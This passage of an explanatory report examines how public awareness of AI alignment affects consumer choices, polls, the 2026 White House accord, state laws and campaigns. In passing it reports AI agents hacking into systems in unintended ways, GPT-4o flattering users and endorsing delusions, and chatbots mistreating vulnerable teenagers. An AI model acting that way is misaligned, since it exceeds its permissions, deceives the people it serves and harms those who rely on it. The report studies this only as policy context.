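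These results suggest that a company could profit if people trust its product. But people may trust a product for its brand or its pleasant manner, so the results don't show that a company would profit from making its product more trustworthy.

### Whether buyers can tell products apart

Shoppers can compare robots' prices and battery life on the box, but no label shows how a robot will treat private family information. Researchers avoid this problem in choice experiments by telling participants about each option's ethical attributes. In an experiment described in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), each participant chose between pairs of AI systems 11 times, with four ethical attributes listed for each system. Real buyers must judge such attributes from advertisements, reviews and a short trial.

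A short trial could easily mislead buyers. Pusceddu and colleagues' value-aware robot followed a script and had no working model of anybody's values, but it talked as if it did, and this convinced most participants. A company could write the same lines for a robot that repeats everything it hears, or make one capable of the "weaponized empathy" that Yun and colleagues fear.

*Value Projection. Humans perception of a humanoid robot in moral contexts* reports that participants tended to see the robot iCub as a moral agent whichever of three descriptions of its abilities they were given, probably because it looks humanlike. According to CORDIS, VALAWAI also produced a report on the best strategies for getting people to see AI systems as moral agents. Such strategies could help a careful company explain a good robot, but they would work just as well for a careless company with a bad one. If buyers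 can't tell the robots apart, the careless company can make the same claims and charge less.

Using an assistant might build trust in it where advertising doesn't. In Zou's survey, 41% of people who had heard of Anthropic's chatbot Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude through use, but they may also have started using it because they trusted it, and it's impossible to tell from these figures. ChatGPT's users trusted it about as much, at roughly 78%, so the two assistants differed mainly in how much non-users trusted them. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery increases trust, so a high rating from users is not good evidence that an assistant shares their values.

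Some users also see safeguards as faults. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed AI users in late 2025, mainly through technology forums. The most common complaints were false information and content filtering, and Grok attracted people because of its content policy. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request, as its designers intended, may therefore lose a customer. The researchers asked about nine reasons for choosing a chatbot, including price, speed and answer quality, but they didn't include safety, so the survey can't show how many people would have chosen it.

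These users would have found it easy to leave a chatbot they disliked. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used two or more chatbots in the past six months. Such enthusiasts are not typical of the public, but four in five users in Zou's broader sample had also tried a second assistant.

### Rising use despite concern

People seem to use AI quite differently from how they talk about it. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 80% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, yet Americans were using it for more purposes than in April 2025.

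| Use of AI tools | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researching topics they are curious about | 37% | 51% |
| Analysing data | 17% | 27% |
| Creating images | 16% | 24% |
| School or work projects | 24% | 27% |
| Never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |

At least 31% of Americans must be both concerned about AI and using it for research, since the 80% who are concerned and the 51% who use it add up to 131%. Only 21% said they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, so at least 30% use it for research without trusting it that often.

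The concern may still be sincere. People can worry about what AI will do to the country and still ask it about a leaking tap, because one person's refusal to use a chatbot would hardly affect the country. They may also be careful about what they use it for. In the same poll, 20% had used AI for medical advice, 15% for personal advice and 5% for companionship. Some may have avoided these uses because mistakes would matter more, though others may already have had doctors and friends to turn to.

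Rising use shows that concern doesn't keep most people away from AI, but concern may still affect how much they use it or which product they choose. Quinnipiac didn't ask about either effect, and anyone who switched from one chatbot to another would still have counted as a user.

### When users changed chatbot

At the end of February 2026, many Americans switched chatbots, or at least tried another one. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its contract on 27 February. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). People on social media urged one another to delete ChatGPT.

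*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's American store the same day, and on 2 March its daily American downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Some people spent money as well as protesting, as Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on the Friday and a further 25% on the Saturday.

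These were real choices, so they are stronger evidence than survey answers about imaginary products. Buyers could also easily tell the companies apart, because the news named both and explained what each had done. But the difference in policy may have been smaller than many users thought. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted.

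Users were also reacting to the developers' conduct rather than to how the chatbots behaved. Some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Donald Trump. Others may have downloaded Claude out of curiosity after seeing it in the news, and Anthropic had recently made it easier to transfer memories from another chatbot. The episode shows that a dispute over values can lead customers to switch chatbots, but it is weak evidence that they would pay for a better-aligned machine.

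ChatGPT's daily American users were down only 2% from the previous week, but the same number of people could make a large difference to Claude. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the United States, 2% of ChatGPT's audience would be 1.2 times Claude's entire audience (0.02 × 60). A small company can therefore have good reason to appeal to customers who care about its values, even when most people don't change what they use.

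It is less clear how long the movement lasted. In Zou's June survey, 58% of American AI users still used ChatGPT as their main assistant, and 7% used Claude. Zou didn't run the same survey before the dispute, so we can't tell how many of that 7% had switched because of it.

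## Whether awareness changes how AI is governed

Families who can't tell which home robots are discreet could rely on the law instead. If a law required every home robot to keep its owners' health information private, nobody would have to compare robots or even know that they differ. But politicians have to want such a law and somebody has to decide what it says, and public awareness could affect both.

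### How low awareness could shape the rules

Politicians have little reason to act on a problem that voters haven't noticed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that broad support for regulation isn't enough, because elites and institutions mostly set policy on issues that rank low with voters. They cite the American cryptocurrency lobby's political success and new political funds that aim to elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks, so they have an interest in concluding that mobilisation matters.

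Low awareness could also leave the choice of values to companies and specialists. A law that requires home robots to respect privacy doesn't settle whether a robot should tell a father where his 17-year-old daughter is. If voters have never thought about such cases, the robot's maker will decide, perhaps with advice from a standards committee, and may well side with the father because he probably paid for the robot.

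Legislators may also focus on harms that people can see and complain about, such as noise from data centres, and leave less visible ones, such as chatbots that flatter their users, unregulated.

On the other hand, people often support sound rules without understanding the technical details. Someone who couldn't follow a clinical trial report can still want companies to test medicines before selling them. To judge that policy, they need only know that medicines can do harm that buyers can't detect, and trust whoever checks them.

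Americans seem willing to leave much of the decision-making about advanced AI to experts. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine its course, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second. However, the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% have little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

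Voters who rely on experts must still be able to tell a useful rule from a useless one. One bill might require home robots to pass a test of whether they follow orders, while a rival bill might require a test of how they answer guests' awkward questions. The robot that told the neighbour about the clinic would pass the first test, because nobody had ordered it to keep quiet. A voter who thinks robots cause trouble only when they break down or disobey would see nothing wrong with the first bill. Voters don't need the technical details, but they do need to know that a machine can work properly and still act against people's values.

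### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

The polls of September 2026 found that large majorities favored caution. The figures below come from the Quinnipiac University Poll, the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times, and the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times. The rest of Quinnipiac's results on pace come from the Egyptian news site El Balad.

| Poll | Question | For caution | Against |
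|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Should the United States establish guardrails for AI? | 91% call it very or somewhat important | 7% call it unimportant |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support | 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | What should companies do about powerful AI? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% slow down | 14% keep the current pace, 5% go faster |
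| Reuters/Ipsos | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries? | 73% safely | 23% stay ahead |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good | 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |

About a third of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer, which may explain why the 55% who said a slowdown would be good is lower than the figures from the other polls. Among those who took a side, 55 ÷ (55 + 13), or about 81%, favoured slowing down, close to the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to stop or slow down.

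The 91% figure is the least informative because the question included no drawbacks and let people imagine any guardrails they liked. The question about safety standards did include slower development, and support was still 86%. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) went further by presenting most policies with the strongest objection to them. In June, its 1,007 likely voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The institute favours caution and used an opt-in panel, but including the objections should have exposed people who were just agreeing with anything that sounded sensible.

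People also want the United States to compete. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before staying ahead in innovation and 69% called it important to compete with China on AI, so at least half held both views. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI. Politicians who oppose regulation can appeal to this wish to compete, as President Donald Trump does when he argues that slowing down would help China.

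People agree less on who should be in charge of regulating AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but disagreed about who should regulate. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, according to Labow. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation but doubted that the Democrats would do better.

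This distrust may weaken the pressure on politicians as much as any lack of awareness does, because voters who expect nothing better from the other party have no reason to switch.

The polls also leave open whether people want the standards to prevent misuse, value mismatch or both.

### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, the day before Quinnipiac published its results, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, to have both an internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have a board committee oversee the process.

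Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported requiring companies to meet independent standards. The auditors are the part of the accord that comes closest to this, but the accord is not a law, and the companies will meet to set the standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so a company could pick an easier test than its rivals.

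The accord mentions alignment, a term that most voters probably couldn't define. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promised to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also promised that their models would not hack into systems in unintended ways, which OpenAI's agents had done that summer. The mention of alignment suggests that specialists' ideas can make it into such an agreement even when most of the public hasn't heard of them.

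The accord's stated aim is technology that "behaves as intended", which in practice means as the company intends. A good audit might have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI hadn't meant the model to endorse delusions. But if a company intends its home robot to answer every guest's questions fully, the robot that mentions the clinic is behaving as intended and would pass an audit. Companies could therefore end up choosing the values even under a well-run system of audits. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later, which would give legislators a chance to ask whose intentions should count.

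Some states have passed binding laws. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. The next month, California enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York enacted a similar law in December. The Illinois law fits the prediction that legislators act on harms people can see, since chatbots were already giving people mental health advice. The other two don't, because they mainly concern catastrophes that haven't happened. None of the three laws covers gossip by home robots.

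More AI laws may follow. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) counts over 1,000 AI bills in the last two state legislative sessions. Cato, a libertarian think tank wary of regulation, worries that one state's law could in effect apply nationwide, because developers would rather build one model than a separate one for each state. If so, legislators in a large state could change how chatbots behave across the country, regardless of what people in other states know or want.

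### What would show that opinion caused a law

A government can adopt a popular policy for other reasons, so it helps to check whether opinion changed before the policy did. Gallup had earlier found that 9% of Americans wanted the government to put rapid development before safety rules and 11% were unsure, leaving about 80% who wanted to keep the rules even if development slowed. An earlier poll in TIME also found that both Democrats and Republicans favoured some limits. Support for caution was already high well before September 2026, so it can't explain why the accord came when it did. The break-in by OpenAI's agents and the companies' own calls for a slowdown are better explanations.

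Public opinion may still have been necessary for the accord. Trump favours fast development, and he might have signed nothing if voters had been indifferent. But a president who felt strong pressure might have backed a law instead of a voluntary accord. Drafts of the accord, or officials' accounts of which polls they discussed, would help show how much voters mattered.

Comparing states is another possibility. If opinion causes laws, states with more worried voters should pass more of them. The trouble is that there are only 50 states. Suppose 12 of the 25 most worried states passed a law, compared with 6 of the 25 least worried. The difference is 24 percentage points, but its margin of error is:

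1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/25 + 0.24 × 0.76/25) ≈ 0.26

Even a rate twice as high could be due to chance. Public opinion may also vary too little between states for a useful comparison. In exit polls that Cato quotes, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi agreed that AI would hurt society. Differences that small are unlikely to explain why one state regulates AI and another doesn't.

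Experiments would give better evidence. To test whether public opinion affects legislators' votes, researchers could poll voters on a forthcoming AI bill, send the results to a random half of a state's legislators, and see whether they voted more in line with their districts than the other half did. To test the effect of awareness, a campaign could teach people about value mismatch in randomly chosen districts. If legislators from those districts then received more letters about it and proposed more rules on it than legislators from other districts, the campaign would be the likely cause.

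### The November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, in the first national elections after the summer's news. Most of the evidence points to causes other than support for AI regulation, though some campaigners will see the result as a mandate for it. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports a survey of about 80,000 voters, most of whom considered the economy or the state of democracy the country's top issue. About four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump.

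In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But in a *New York Times*/Siena poll in October, fewer than 1% of voters said AI and data centres mattered most to their vote for Congress.

Exit polls seem to show a larger effect. In Ohio, 55% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and these voters were more likely than others to choose the Democratic candidate. But Democrats were already more worried about AI. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres might sincerely call them a major factor, even if she would have voted Democratic anyway.

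Republican voters provide a better test, because their worry conflicts with their party loyalty. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. For most of them, the issue wasn't important enough to change their vote. It may have swayed a few, which could matter in a close race. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio made data centres central to their campaigns.

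Voters changed the rules directly through local ballot measures. The great majority of measures to restrict data centres passed, including 21 in Ohio. They ranged from bans to requirements for planning approval. No comparable vote took place on how AI systems should behave.

This is good evidence that people regulate the harms they can see, although some may have been voting on AI as a whole rather than on the data centre. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But banning a data centre doesn't change how a chatbot behaves towards its users, because the company can build elsewhere and train the same model.

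The new Congress may take up other parts of the problem, such as data privacy and chatbots used by young people. Cato thinks the parties could agree on both, but it also expects conflict with a White House that prefers companies to regulate themselves. If Congress passes such laws in 2027, the election will have made a difference, though mainly because voters who cared about other issues elected different people.

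### Which messages people find compelling

Campaigners who want AI to count for more in elections have to decide what to talk about. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find which were most likely to make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

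Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). In its simplest form, the score for such a test is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that 1,200 people picked as most compelling and 500 as least compelling, out of 3,500 showings, would score 0.2. With this method, people can't give every message top marks, as they easily could if they rated messages one at a time.

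Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which also scored the most consistently. Existential risk came last on average and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

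A message's wording mattered as well as its theme. One message about mental health, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore", scored badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without that message, the average was zero. Each theme had only three messages, so better writing could have changed some of the rankings, although the gap between the top and bottom themes appeared across the different styles of message.

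A more basic limit is that the test can show which messages to prefer but not whether any of them would work. Every question produces one most compelling and one least compelling message, so the scores must average about zero however persuasive the messages are. Existential risk would have come last even if all 18 messages had led people to protest, as long as the other 15 were slightly more effective.

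Participants in the test also didn't have to sign a petition or write to a representative. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The jobs theme, which had the highest score, may therefore lead to less political action than the theme about children. The test also took place before the alarming news of summer 2026, which may have made loss of control feel less remote.

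### What a campaign about alignment could achieve

The results are discouraging for efforts to teach the public about alignment through warnings of extinction. They are less informative about teaching it through everyday cases, because none of the six themes was about a machine that works properly but acts against people's values. The messages about children probably came closest. In focus groups, participants repeatedly mentioned Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit and wide coverage of how chatbots treat vulnerable people. A chatbot that keeps a distressed teenager talking when he needs other help is a serious case of value mismatch.

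Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite well-known warnings from experts, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news about suicides spread in late August 2025. People may search out of curiosity as easily as from a wish for new laws, but they do so without being prompted by a pollster.

A campaign that uses such cases could win attention without teaching people much about alignment. Frightened parents may demand a ban on chatbots for anyone under 18. A ban would protect some children, but the chatbot would behave as before with adults, including a lonely 19-year-old. To teach alignment, the campaign would also have to explain how training can produce such behaviour by accident, as it did with GPT-4o. That explanation would take longer than a slogan and may be less moving.

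Most Americans (86%) already support safety standards, so a campaign could do more by making the issue a higher priority for them and helping them judge particular rules. Campaigners could test whether it worked by checking whether people who saw their material were more likely to contact a representative than people who saw a message about jobs.

It may be more efficient to start with people who are likely to pass the idea on. Trippenbach and colleagues used surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries to sort respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes. They recommend two groups whose members often vote, take part in civic action and know about AI. Members of one of these groups, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI a lot but worry about its risks. Legislators' advisers and the new auditors would be an even smaller audience. If most voters leave the details to experts, it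 is important that the experts have considered risks such as gossiping robots as well as chemical weapons.

### Asking the public to help write a machine's rules

Developers can also ask the public directly which values their systems should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles used to train a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that identifies groups of people with similar opinions.

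About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each version. The two performed about equally well on language and math tests, but the model trained on the public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic did not adopt the full public constitution, but in 2024 it added a disability rights principle from the project to the constitution for Claude, its commercial chatbot.

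In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to difficult requests. It then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some passages where they didn't.

Participants in such projects don't need to have heard of alignment, because the organisers show them the choices, much as jurors learn what they need during the trial. This makes public input a promising answer to the worry that companies and experts will choose the values by themselves. It can also produce more specific results than a national poll. An engineer would find "the robot should let a 17-year-old decide who hears about her health" much more useful than a finding of 86% support for safety standards.

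However, the developer chooses the questions and decides which answers to use. Looking for statements that most people accept also tends to leave out the hardest cases. If parents and teenagers vote opposite ways on the daughter's privacy, neither side's principle may gain enough support to enter the constitution, and the company will have to decide itself.

Public input also can't create the pressure that wide awareness does. A thousand participants are about one in every 270,000 American adults, too few to worry any politician, and a company can end the exercise whenever it becomes inconvenient. Participants also can't easily check whether the finished chatbot follows the principles they voted for. They would need outside testers with access to the model, and a law granting that access is more likely to pass if many voters understand why a good list of principles isn't enough.
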